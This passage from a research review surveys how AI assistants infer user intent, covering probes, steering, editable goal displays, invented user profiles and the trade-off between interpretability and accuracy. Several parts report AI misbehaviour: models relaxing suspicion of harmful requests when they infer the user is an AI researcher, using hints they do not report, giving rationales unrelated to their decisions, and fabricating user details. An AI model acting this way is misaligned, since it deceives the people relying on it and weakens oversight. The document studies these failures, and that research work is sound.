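The gain is clear in the first three models. In the others, the default was already high and the confidence intervals overlap. Kwon ran a control in two Qwen models, where steering in 48 random directions of the same size never matched the effect. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 of the replies without knowing which came from a steered model, and their majority verdicts showed the same improvement.

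Kwon's figures suggest that the models give the intent too little weight, although he describes it as "discarded". By default, Llama-3.1-8B offered feedback to 43% of the people who wanted recognition and to 68% of those who asked for criticism, so its replies did depend on the intent. They also reflected a strong tendency to offer feedback.

At the strength that fixed the replies to people who wanted recognition, steering also suppressed criticism that others had asked for. The rate of such criticism fell from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 77% to 7% and 80% to 12% in two Qwen models. For people who wanted recognition, plainly telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted worked almost as well as steering, raising the rate of suitable replies to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered that rate to 45%.

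In the same model, the intent was fully readable at layer 24. Steering at that layer had almost no effect, but steering at layer 28 raised the rate to 100%. This fits the idea that the model infers the intent in earlier layers and uses it in later ones. Kwon cautions that probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for information that models act on.

Kwon's results were weaker for his second kind of intent, which is whether people who describe a difficulty want support or a solution. The probe scored 71% to 86%, but steering towards "support" had no more effect than steering in random directions. The evidence that models represent intent is therefore broader than the evidence that this representation controls their replies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, artificial messages. Kwon tested only 23 messages that didn't come from his templates, and he wrote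 those himself.

### Training a probe on the model's own answers

When a probe's output doesn't match a label describing the real user, the probe may be wrong, or the model may have formed a false impression that the probe reads correctly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* by using the model's own answers as labels. After each conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives to each option. They average over several wordings and orders of the options because models tend to favour options in certain positions.

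The questions cover 13 attributes. Some are demographic, while others concern the interaction, such as the user's trust in AI, whether the user wants the truth or confirmation, and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. The method then uses two copies of the same model, neither of which changes during training:

1. The first copy reads the conversation. A learned matrix A compresses its activations h into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
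2. The second copy sees only a question about the user. A second matrix, B, turns the user vector back into activations, and the system adds Bv to those of the second copy.
3. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match those the model gives after reading the whole conversation.

The second copy never sees the conversation, so its only information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues trained the method on 50,000 real chats and adversarial prompts, then compared the user vector with the full activations of three models. To test how well user information could be read from each, they trained linear probes and calculated an F1 score that counts rare and common values equally. To test steering, they measured how often an intervention changed the model's answer about the user to a chosen value.

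| Model | F1, user vector | F1, full activations | Answers changed, user vector | Answers changed, full activations | Answers changed, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector keeps almost everything that a linear probe can read, and intervening on it works much better than ordinary steering. Ordinary steering can fail, as it did for Kwon at layer 24, so a failed intervention is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The interventions were not very precise, though: in Llama-3.1-8B, steering one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the others. Most of these trials measured the model's answers to questions about the user, which may differ from what it relies on when helping with something else.

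Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial messages did poorly on natural conversations. In the training messages, users stated an attribute outright, such as not having much money, before giving an unrelated task. The probes had an F1 score of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would give 0.34. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which were the users' statements for the artificial messages and the model's answers for the natural conversations. Even so, near-perfect scores on artificial messages are weak evidence that a probe will work with real users. TalkTuner's drop, to 78%, was smaller, perhaps because its training conversations only implied the traits.

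Most of the user vector is the same for everyone. This shared part describes a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, so a reading of "middle-income" may mean only that the conversation contained no evidence about income. The directions for adversarial intent, hostility, scepticism about AI and low tolerance for its errors are also nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical. A probe could therefore indicate adversarial intent when the user is only sceptical. This mistake can matter because the intent a model infers can affect whether it refuses a request.

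The intents in these studies are also very coarse. Kwon's probe and this one each choose between only two values. Neither could tell whether a user intends to make a stew or a salad, and like the recipe lists in earlier sections, they divide all the probability among the options they have. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) avoids a fixed list by training a second model to answer free-form questions about the first model's activations, which must first pass through a small set of active concepts. The method identified user attributes accurately and revealed that models had used hints they did not report using.

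### When an agent acts against its own information

A language model acting as an agent chooses many steps in sequence, so it has more chances to act without using what it represents. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The beliefs concern the agent's own situation, not a user, but the setting is useful because the right belief and the best action are always known.

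Probes estimate where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A second model, fitted to the agent's choices, estimates how much it values each position. The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by not choosing the best action under its decoded beliefs:

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the action taken

Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the agent is in a cell where moving right is worth 2 and moving up is worth 1, and a 20% probability that it is in a cell where moving right is worth 0 and moving up is worth 1. Moving right has an expected value of 1.6 and moving up 1.0, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

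Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The decoded beliefs became less accurate over the same interval. In situations the probes had not seen, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 34.8% to 13.1% for the exact position. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the actions more consistent with the beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model of the agent's values predicted only 29.2% of its actions before reasoning and 45.2% after.

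Independently of those estimates, there were three cases where the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, but they show that an accurate answer about a situation doesn't guarantee a sensible action. An assistant might likewise identify a user's goal but fail to act on it, for example by correctly answering that the cook is making stew and still fetching the salad bowl.

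Okcu and colleagues also tried to change which action the agent chose. When they added a sentence to its reasoning that recommended its second-choice action, that action became its first choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident the agent had been. Steering its activations towards a target action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change, even though a probe at the same place could predict how decided the agent was. They leave open the possibility that the agent uses the information there, since a different edit might have worked.

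*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similarly loose connection between models' beliefs about another player and how they played. The researchers steered models towards believing that an opponent was following a certain strategy, and compared their play with how they played when the opponent really was following it. Steering moved their play in the right direction in around 70% of trials, which the paper describes as a weak influence.

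### What designers and users can check

A designer with access to a model's activations can check whether the model represents a user's goal, at which layer, and whether changing that representation changes the reply. These checks can distinguish two faults that produce the same reply. If a cook wants a quick meal and the model recommends a three-hour stew, the model may not have represented the need for speed, or it may have represented it but still followed a tendency to recommend elaborate dishes. More context might fix the first fault, while the second calls for a clear instruction or further training. The diagnosis is meaningful only if the probe used to read the goal works on real conversations. If changing the representation doesn't change the reply, the designer can conclude little before trying other layers and directions.

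Users need a display like TalkTuner's. As with any displayed inference, they can quickly spot a wrong one, and they can test whether an attribute affects the answer by pinning a different value and asking again. However, they can't tell whether a probe labelled "adversarial intent" is detecting scepticism instead, or whether the system has inferred something that the dashboard doesn't show. Even when the display is correct, the next reply may not follow it. For goals, it may be simpler to have the model state its inference in words that the user can edit, although those words may not match the activations.

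All of this requires white-box access, the ability to record the model's activations and, for steering, to change them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open model, but a closed model can be studied this way only by its developer or people the developer gives access to. The largest model that Kwon probed had 32 billion parameters, and he notes that the leading commercial systems can't be studied this way.

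Outsiders can still compare how a closed model behaves with different users. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that some frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour when they inferred that the user was a particular AI researcher or worked for certain AI organisations. The effects varied between models and between the people they recognised. Such comparisons can show that an inference about the user affects a model's behaviour, but a user cannot see during a conversation which inference the model has made.

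## Intent that a language model states in words and the user can edit

A language model can also state in words what it infers the user wants. Unlike a probe, this method requires no access to the model's activations, and it can name a goal that no designer listed in advance. In the earlier example, the recipe list did not include curry, but a language model can still write "curry" when the cook reaches for curry paste.

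In these systems, a language model proposes goals that would fit what the user has done and said, ideally with the evidence for each goal and a confidence level. The system shows the goals to the user, accepts corrections, revises its plan, and then repeats the process. Suppose a cook asks for "something quick" and takes out onions and stock. The assistant might display "vegetable stew, because of the onions and stock (fairly sure)" and "ready within half an hour, because you said 'quick' (very sure)". The cook changes "stew" to "curry" and leaves the second goal unchanged, so the assistant fetches the curry paste.

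Letting users edit a language model's statements of their intent works only if the statements are mostly accurate and the assistant acts on them. A language model can write a convincing statement that is inaccurate or that the assistant does not act on.

### Proposing and ranking goals in words

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the assistance game, a mathematical model of a helper who has to infer a person's goal while helping. Standard versions assume one fixed goal from a known set. The paper's version uses a set of goals in plain language that can change during the conversation. In its example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", and adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question.

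Their method is called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including plausible ones that the user has not mentioned, and removes those that have become unlikely. In one version of the method, the model then compares the remaining candidates in pairs. The more likely candidate gets two points in its favour, and the other gets two points against. If the two seem equally likely, each gets a point in its favour, and if they seem equally unlikely, each gets a point against. A candidate's score is:

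score = points in favour / (points in favour + points against)

Suppose "curry" wins three comparisons and loses one. It then has six points in favour and two against, so its score is 0.75. GOOD uses the points to define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. With nine wins and three losses, the score would still be 0.75, but its variance would fall from 0.021 to 0.0075. The agent acts on goals with a high enough score and a low enough variance. It also keeps the other candidates so that it can ask the user about them.

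GOOD's rule for ties could help reveal when the user's goal is missing from the candidates. Unlike posterior probabilities, GOOD's scores don't have to add up to one, so they will all be zero if the model judges both candidates in every pair equally unlikely. However, a poor candidate still earns full points for beating a worse one, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good fit.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison always ranked one of them first. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate did so 59% or 63% of the time, depending on the model. When the model generated the candidates, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. The hard part is therefore generating the right goal. An open list can still lack the true goal, but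 the omission then comes from the model rather than the designer.

They also tested GOOD with simulated users in shopping, household robotics and coding. At least one version matched or outperformed agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but this was almost guaranteed because the scoring penalised any system that did not display its goals.

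### When a question is worth the interruption

The cooking robot that asks about red or white sauce uses Ghose and colleagues' method, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference). Its language model keeps a one-sentence summary of the task so far. The model uses this summary and the cook's words and actions to propose dishes and score how well each one fits.

BALI measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely:

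H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

The robot asks a question if its uncertainty, H divided by the logarithm of the number of goals, is greater than the penalty for interrupting. This uncertainty ranges from 0 to 1. For three dishes with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.73. For probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 0.36. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. If it fell from 1 to 0.4 over ten steps, the robot would wait five steps before asking in the first case and would not ask in the second.

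The robot calculates how each possible answer to a question would change its probabilities, then asks the question that reduces entropy most on average. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait. For simplicity, the calculation treats all answers as equally likely, so it overrates questions that would reveal the cook's intent only if the cook gave an unlikely answer.

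In 967 simulated tasks, BALI ranked the correct dish first at 57.5% of steps when the robot asked no questions. When it asked questions, roughly two per task, this rose to 75.2% or 78.9%, depending on the language model. GOOD, which used only dialogue, was about as accurate (56.7%) as BALI without questions, but its robot took 13.4 unnecessary steps per task, compared with 4.9 for BALI. Even without questions, the correct dish was among BALI's top three at 98% of steps, so a screen showing those three would nearly always have let the cook pick the right one.

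The size of the gain from questions is uncertain. Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came on average 6–7% of the way through a task, so the robot should have been right at more than 90% of steps. The simulated cooks also made no mistakes and never changed their goal. In three trials with a physical robot, inference took 12 to 14 seconds per step, which is slow for someone who is cooking.

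### Rules that a team can edit

GOOD and BALI infer one person's goals for one task. *IntentLint* saves inferred goals for a team of data analysts who share a notebook, a document that combines code, results and comments. An analyst may have removed certain data for a good reason but not written the reason down, and an AI assistant can then write code for a colleague that contradicts that decision.

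The tool's name comes from linters, programs that check code for likely errors. When an analyst types a request to the AI assistant, one language-model agent infers the intent behind it from the request and the notebook, and proposes a rule. The analyst can accept, edit or reject it. Each rule has:

- a name and an author;
- a severity level (information, warning or error);
- a description in plain language;
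- the condition that triggers it;
- the part of the notebook that led the system to propose it.

The last item gives the evidence for the inference. There is no measure of confidence.

Another agent checks the request against the existing rules before the assistant writes any code. In one example, an analyst asks to "add correlation analysis of all the variables". The system warns that it is unclear which data to use, suggests specific variables, and proposes a new rule for correlation analyses. Edits to a rule apply to the whole team, but each member can switch off rules that don't suit their work.

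Sixteen analysts each spent 20 minutes with IntentLint and 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, extending notebooks about house prices and staff turnover. They said that with IntentLint they understood their collaborators' intent better and thought more about their own choices. The "collaborators" were comments and code that the researchers had prepared in advance, so nobody could object if the system misread their intent. IntentLint showed an average of 22 linting messages per session, or about one a minute. The study did not examine whether the analyses improved.

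To test the rule checks, two people judged whether the rule should have been triggered in each of 860 request-rule pairs. The system's agreement with them averaged 0.86 but was 0.64 for the worst rule. This tests whether the system applies rules correctly, but only the analyst can judge whether a proposed rule captures what they meant.

### How often models find a goal that nobody stated

People leave a goal unstated when they assume the system already knows it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account, which causes overdraft fees.

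They used 500 artificial planning problems to test how well language models find such goals. In each problem, a simulated person has two to six goals, and a robot knows only some of them. The model receives the robot's goals, the plan the person expects the robot to follow, and the differences between the actual situation and what the person believes. An answer counts as correct only if it lists all of the person's goals and nothing else.

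None of the models asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions and answered them before the models listed the goals. The table shows the share of exactly correct lists for the two models with the most complete results, with the same wording of the main prompt in both experiments. The averages are simple means of the five rows.

| Type of problem | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with questions |
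|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Preparing snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Directing rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Directing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Average | 18% | 24% | 29% | 24% |

Questions helped both models with the blocks, but Qwen did worse on the other four types of problem. One reason is that the models more often added goals the person did not have, in 36% of Qwen's answers, up from 11%, and in 33% of Gemma's, up from 17%.

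These results are weak evidence of how much a real person's answers would help, because another language model played the person. It often listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones might do better.

Exact identification is also a stricter test than an editable display needs. Without questions, Qwen found 88% of the goals in the rover problems but got the whole list right in only 52% of the problems. A user can quickly delete an unwanted goal from a nearly correct list, whereas an agent that acts without showing the list will carry out that goal too.

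### Whether inferring intent or belief improves the help

Users sometimes state exactly what they want done but base the request on a mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees an error message about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong software environment, so reinstalling the package would not fix the error. In an exploratory analysis of recorded coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged 47% of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. Agents noticed and adapted to the problem in only 19.1% of these cases.

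They then built 390 artificial scenarios about software, personal preferences, culture and education, each with a user who held a false belief. In one condition, they used three separate requests to have the model infer that belief, infer the user's background and propose a solution, so the solution did not draw on the stated inferences. In the other, they used a single request to have the model state both inferences and use them in its solution.

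The single request produced better solutions in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and domain. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 24 to 37 out of 100. Telling it to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised the score only to 26, so more reasoning alone does not explain the gain. Giving it ten turns of earlier conversation raised its scores to between 62 and 78. A language model scored the solutions using checklists, and its judgments usually matched those of human experts on a sample.

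AURA (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about a simulated town, infers the need behind a question before looking anything up. In one example, someone asks "where is Lin Wei?" but wants to know if she is free to talk. The system first writes a structured note containing the literal question, possible unstated needs, recommended tools, a confidence level, a rationale, and a "gap" score from 0 to 1 for how far a literal answer would fall short. The gap score limits how many facts the system may look up, with none allowed below 0.2 and up to three at 0.6.

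On 100 questions of this kind, AURA's answers scored 0.804 out of 1 for covering the unstated need, compared with 0.733 for an agent that used the same tools without inferring intent. Most of the note was unnecessary, because the system scored 0.827 when it kept the limit set by the gap score but ignored the recommended tools and used a fixed order. The gap score worked as a trigger for looking something up, but higher scores went with smaller benefits (a correlation of −0.33), so a user would be wrong to read "gap: 0.9" as a sign that looking things up mattered especially for that question.

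Human raters scored the full version of AURA significantly lower than the simpler agent on factual accuracy. They scored it higher on three other qualities, but those differences were too small to be reliable. Its answers were nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues conclude that they contain more claims but that the information the system looks up supports a smaller share of them.

### Profiles that the model invents

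Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how much language models make up about a user. They gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary person, for example that the person is a software engineer, went rock climbing at the weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing the person a birthday present or describing their home. A separate model sorted the 143,616 claims the models made about these people into restated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications.

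Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or fabrications, and the average was 41.6%. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge about whether the claim went beyond the evidence in 95% of cases.

The rate was 58% for describing the home and 27% for choosing a present. The choice of tasks explains part of the average, because nobody can describe a home they know nothing about without inventing something. Choosing a present is closer to what an assistant normally does, but more than a quarter of the claims in that task still lacked adequate support.

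Having a model check its own claims may not be a reliable safeguard. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge flagged 49%, the highest share. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58% of its own claims, while the judge flagged 43%. Models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to have more flagged by the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only 12 models, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval, from −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero.

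Self-checks were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For nine of the 12 models, they usually identified which response had more unsupported claims. A designer could therefore use self-checks to decide which claims to show the user first, but not to choose between models.

Invented claims can also accumulate in an assistant's memory. In a small pilot with two imaginary people, GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round of conversation to 125 after the eighth. The model kept the attribute "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, so some growth was expected. But Sun and colleagues never saw a model withdraw an inference because the person later contradicted it.

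### Statements that do not guide the action

A system may state a user's intent accurately but not act on that statement. Sun and colleagues also asked the 12 models to list what they could infer about each person, with the evidence. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. The same models were much less accurate when they used the facts to write something. If an assistant filled its display by asking for such a list, the user could find nothing to correct there even though the recommendations relied on invented details.

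In BASIS, as in the earlier maze and Overcooked tests, good results are weak evidence that the inference was right. In the education scenarios, the combined request raised Claude Sonnet 5's solution score from 40 to 51, while its scores for inferring the user's belief and background fell slightly. The model may have made better use of inferences it could already make, or the request may only have reminded it that users can be wrong, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

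Changing the information a model receives about the user gives better evidence. When Ruan and colleagues gave some models the user's true belief and background, the solutions generally improved. When they gave descriptions taken from other scenarios, the solutions got worse on average. Written information about a user can therefore change the help a model gives. But the researchers supplied these descriptions, so testing whether a model relies on its own statement would require changing that statement instead.

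A statement that passes this test may still be incomplete, because a model can follow what it has written and also be influenced by something it left out. Okcu and colleagues found that adding a sentence to a grid-world agent's written reasoning often changed the agent's preferred action, so the text affected its choices. *Predictive Concept Decoders* found models that used hints without reporting them.

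Designers can reduce the problem by making the displayed statement an input to the next step. In IntentLint, the analyst and the checking agent read the same rule, so an edit changes what the agent checks for. In AURA, a fixed formula turns the gap score into a limit on look-ups, and anyone can verify that the system followed the formula. AURA's written rationale, the part that reads most like an explanation, affects neither the limit nor the choice of tools.

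Even with this design, the assistant may not act on the edited statement. When the cook changes "stew" to "curry", the model that plans the next step may also receive the earlier conversation, which all pointed to stew. If it follows that conversation instead of the edit, the screen will show "curry" while the assistant keeps making stew.

### What a correction can and cannot repair

A user can correct a wrong goal, add a missing one or delete an unwanted one if the system shows its goals before it acts and then plans from the edited goals. The bank customer could have stopped the rent payment if the chatbot had first shown the goal "pay now from the current account". Correcting the goal after the payment might prevent the same mistake next month, but it would not cancel the overdraft fees.

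The system also has to retain the correction. GOOD proposes new goals after each round of dialogue. If a user edited a goal directly and the dialogue did not include the edit, the model could infer the old goal again from the same evidence. The safest approach is to store corrections separately and give them priority over later inferences.

Users cannot correct an inference that the system never displays. Suppose the assistant has inferred, without displaying it, that the cook has little money. The cook can change "stew" to "curry", but the assistant will keep choosing the cheapest ingredients without showing why. A dashboard like TalkTuner's helps only with the attributes it includes.

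Displaying everything would also be a problem, because few people would read through a profile with 125 entries. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred by the model from identified evidence, or generated by the model without evidence. Users could then review the unsupported items first. If the model assigns the labels, however, they are self-reports too. A program could check the "stated by the user" label more reliably by confirming that the words attributed to the user appear in the conversation.

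Users also can't correct a mistake they share with the system. If an agent displayed "You want to reinstall the missing package", the programmer in the BASIS example would approve it, because he believes the package is missing. His approval would confirm what he asked for, but not that reinstalling the package would fix the program. A fluent statement of what the user already believes may even encourage overreliance. In such cases the agent has to check the belief against the facts and tell the user what it found, which here is that the package is installed but the program is running in a different environment.

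## When explanation costs accuracy and when it does not

Building a network around named concepts raised its accuracy by 11 percentage points in the Minecraft missions, but on drivers' manoeuvres it lowered one network's accuracy by 0.7 points and another's by 5.5. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the designer changes the model or only describes it, and on how much data the model can learn from.

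### Three trade-offs

Debates about the cost of explanation often mix up three trade-offs:

- Readable structure against predictive accuracy. A designer who limits a model to short trees or named concepts may leave out information that would improve its predictions.
- Simplicity against faithfulness. A designer who keeps a complicated model and describes it in a few words may describe it wrongly, although its predictions stay the same.
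- Detail against workload. A fuller explanation takes more effort to read, and a busy reader may absorb less of it.

The word "accuracy" adds to the confusion because it can also mean how closely a simpler explanation matches a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the word this way when it examines how much accuracy users would give up for explainability, so its trade-off is between simplicity and faithfulness to the black box. Its method searches for explanations for which no alternative is both simpler and more faithful, and the user chooses among them.

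### What a missing concept costs

A model that predicts a person's goal only from readable concepts cannot be more accurate than the best model that uses everything the system observes. Let X be the observations, and let C = c(X) be the concepts the system computes from them. Any rule h that picks a goal from C is also a rule for picking a goal from X, because h(c(X)) depends only on X. The best rule for X is therefore at least as accurate as h.

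Predicting the most probable goal from the concepts is as accurate as predicting it from the full input if both always give the same goal. The concepts can then leave out everything else in the input, such as the colour of the cook's apron, without reducing accuracy.

The proof requires that the concepts come from the input. If the cook tells the assistant something the camera could not have shown, such as that guests are coming, the concepts contain new information and can raise the limit. The proof also compares the best possible predictors, which may differ from the ones that training produces.

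Suppose a cook is equally likely to want the pan or the bowl. The direction of the hand's first movement correctly indicates which one 70% of the time, and the cook's gaze does so 90% of the time. Errors in the two cues are independent.

| Hand and gaze | Share of cases | Best guess | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 66% | The object both indicate | 95% |
| Disagree | 34% | The object the cook is looking at | 79% |

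A model that uses both hand direction and gaze infers intent correctly 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a model whose only concept is hand direction. More training data cannot close this gap, but adding a concept for gaze does, and the model remains interpretable.

Gaze alone would also give 90% accuracy, because its weight of evidence is 2.2 and the hand's is only 0.85, so the hand never outweighs it. But the hand affects how confident the model should be. An assistant that asks a question whenever it is less than 85% sure would ask in the 34% of cases where the two signals disagree. With gaze alone, it would be 90% sure every time and never ask. A limited vocabulary can therefore preserve accuracy and still lose information that a collaborator needs.

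When a concept model does worse than an unrestricted one, the designer should look for a missing concept before giving up on readability. The LSTM's lead over GRIT at the roundabout may be due to a missing concept, since GRIT's nine features leave out part of a car's path. The designer should be just as suspicious if the accuracy gap closes without a new concept. A jointly trained network could recover the 20 points by encoding gaze in its score for hand direction, which would make its explanations false.

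### How a constraint can raise accuracy

A model trained on limited data may be much less accurate than it could be. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite and Ben-David (2020) analyse how requiring interpretability affects this, without needing to define interpretability. Training normally picks the model that best fits the data from all those the designer allows. Requiring the model to be interpretable leaves fewer to choose from. This can exclude the most accurate model, but it can also prevent overfitting, which is when training picks a model that fits accidents in the data.

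Suppose the camera also records eight irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether the light is on, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Together with hand and gaze, these make 1,024 combinations. A model that learns a separate answer for each combination from 500 examples would have to guess in about 59% of new cases, because their combination did not appear in the examples. Its accuracy would be about 65%. A readable model that uses only hand and gaze has four combinations to learn and would reach about 90%.

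Even the model that uses only the hand, at 70%, would do better than the unrestricted one. With 100,000 examples, the unrestricted model would also reach about 90%, and the hand-only model would be 20 points behind again. Real networks generalise between similar cases, so they need far fewer examples, but they can overfit in the same way.

Concept labels can also help by giving the network more to learn from. The label "bowl" on a clip gives only the right answer. Adding that the cook was looking at the bowl while the hand moved towards the pan also shows the network which part of the picture mattered.

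Both effects could explain the Minecraft result, because the network had only 75 missions to learn from and the concept labels included what the experimenters had told each player. The loss of accuracy on drivers' manoeuvres could come from missing concepts or from the model being harder to train, and the published figures do not show which.

### Explanations added afterwards

Explaining a finished model without changing it does not reduce its accuracy. For instance, reading a language model's activations with a probe does not change its replies. *Improving Explanations* (2026) mentions this advantage of after-the-fact methods but warns that those that use a simpler stand-in model may be less faithful.

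Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which. In the pan-and-bowl example, suppose a model follows gaze and a stand-in explains it by the direction of the hand. The model is right 90% of the time, but the stand-in agrees with it in only 66% of cases.

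Even a stand-in whose predictions always match the model's can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, although the model does not use race. She argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls such an explanation "how-possibly" because it describes one way the black box might work, not necessarily the way it does.

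Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a mistake in using LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. The researchers first read the wrong entry in LIME's output, which reversed every explanation, so features that raised a prediction appeared to lower it. Measuring the accuracy of the model being explained could not have revealed this. They now check their code on a model whose behaviour they know.

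Language models can also learn to give reasons unrelated to their answers. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions using a planted rule and then state a short rationale, which matched the rule in only some of the models.

### The dispute over readable models

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past offences. She writes that simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones on such data. In one of her examples, which uses data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

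She also argues that readability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

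More generally, many models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be interpretable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no accurate model is interpretable. The accuracy lost is then the difference between the most accurate model overall and the most accurate interpretable one.

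Having many accurate models does not guarantee that one of them is readable. In the pan-and-bowl example, many models could reach 90% accuracy, but none could do so using hand direction as its only concept. Someone has to think of gaze and find a way to measure it. Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable expertise and computation to build, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes this specialist work as a trade-off in itself. The paper also cites physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who expect that, in general, a model loses some performance when it gives up a neural network's flexibility for interpretability.

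The measured loss of accuracy ranges from nothing to a few points. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's online publication, a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of the nearly 100 datasets in one comparison. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports an earlier comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which the best opaque method was on average less than 5% more accurate than the main readable one.

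In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had an AUC of 0.917, and a readable model that adds up one curve per feature had an AUC of 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the black box did nearly as well as the black box itself. The paper concludes that, on these datasets, using a black box with explanations loses little of what the readable model would have shown. This is limited evidence against Rudin's advice, because a predictor built from explanations can do well using features that the black box does not use.

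The evidence is still limited. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 readable models on a public benchmark, reports little empirical guidance on how such models compare. Most of these results come from tables of meaningful features, so they apply most directly to systems like GRIT. An intent model that works from video or conversation first has to extract those features, and neural networks have their greatest advantage at that step.

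### Measuring whether readable models are easier to understand

The dispute assumes that people understand trees and formulas better than black boxes. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both this assumption and the difference in accuracy in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of readable model to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. They therefore also measured precision in the top quarter, which is how often a model is right about the cases it ranks highest.

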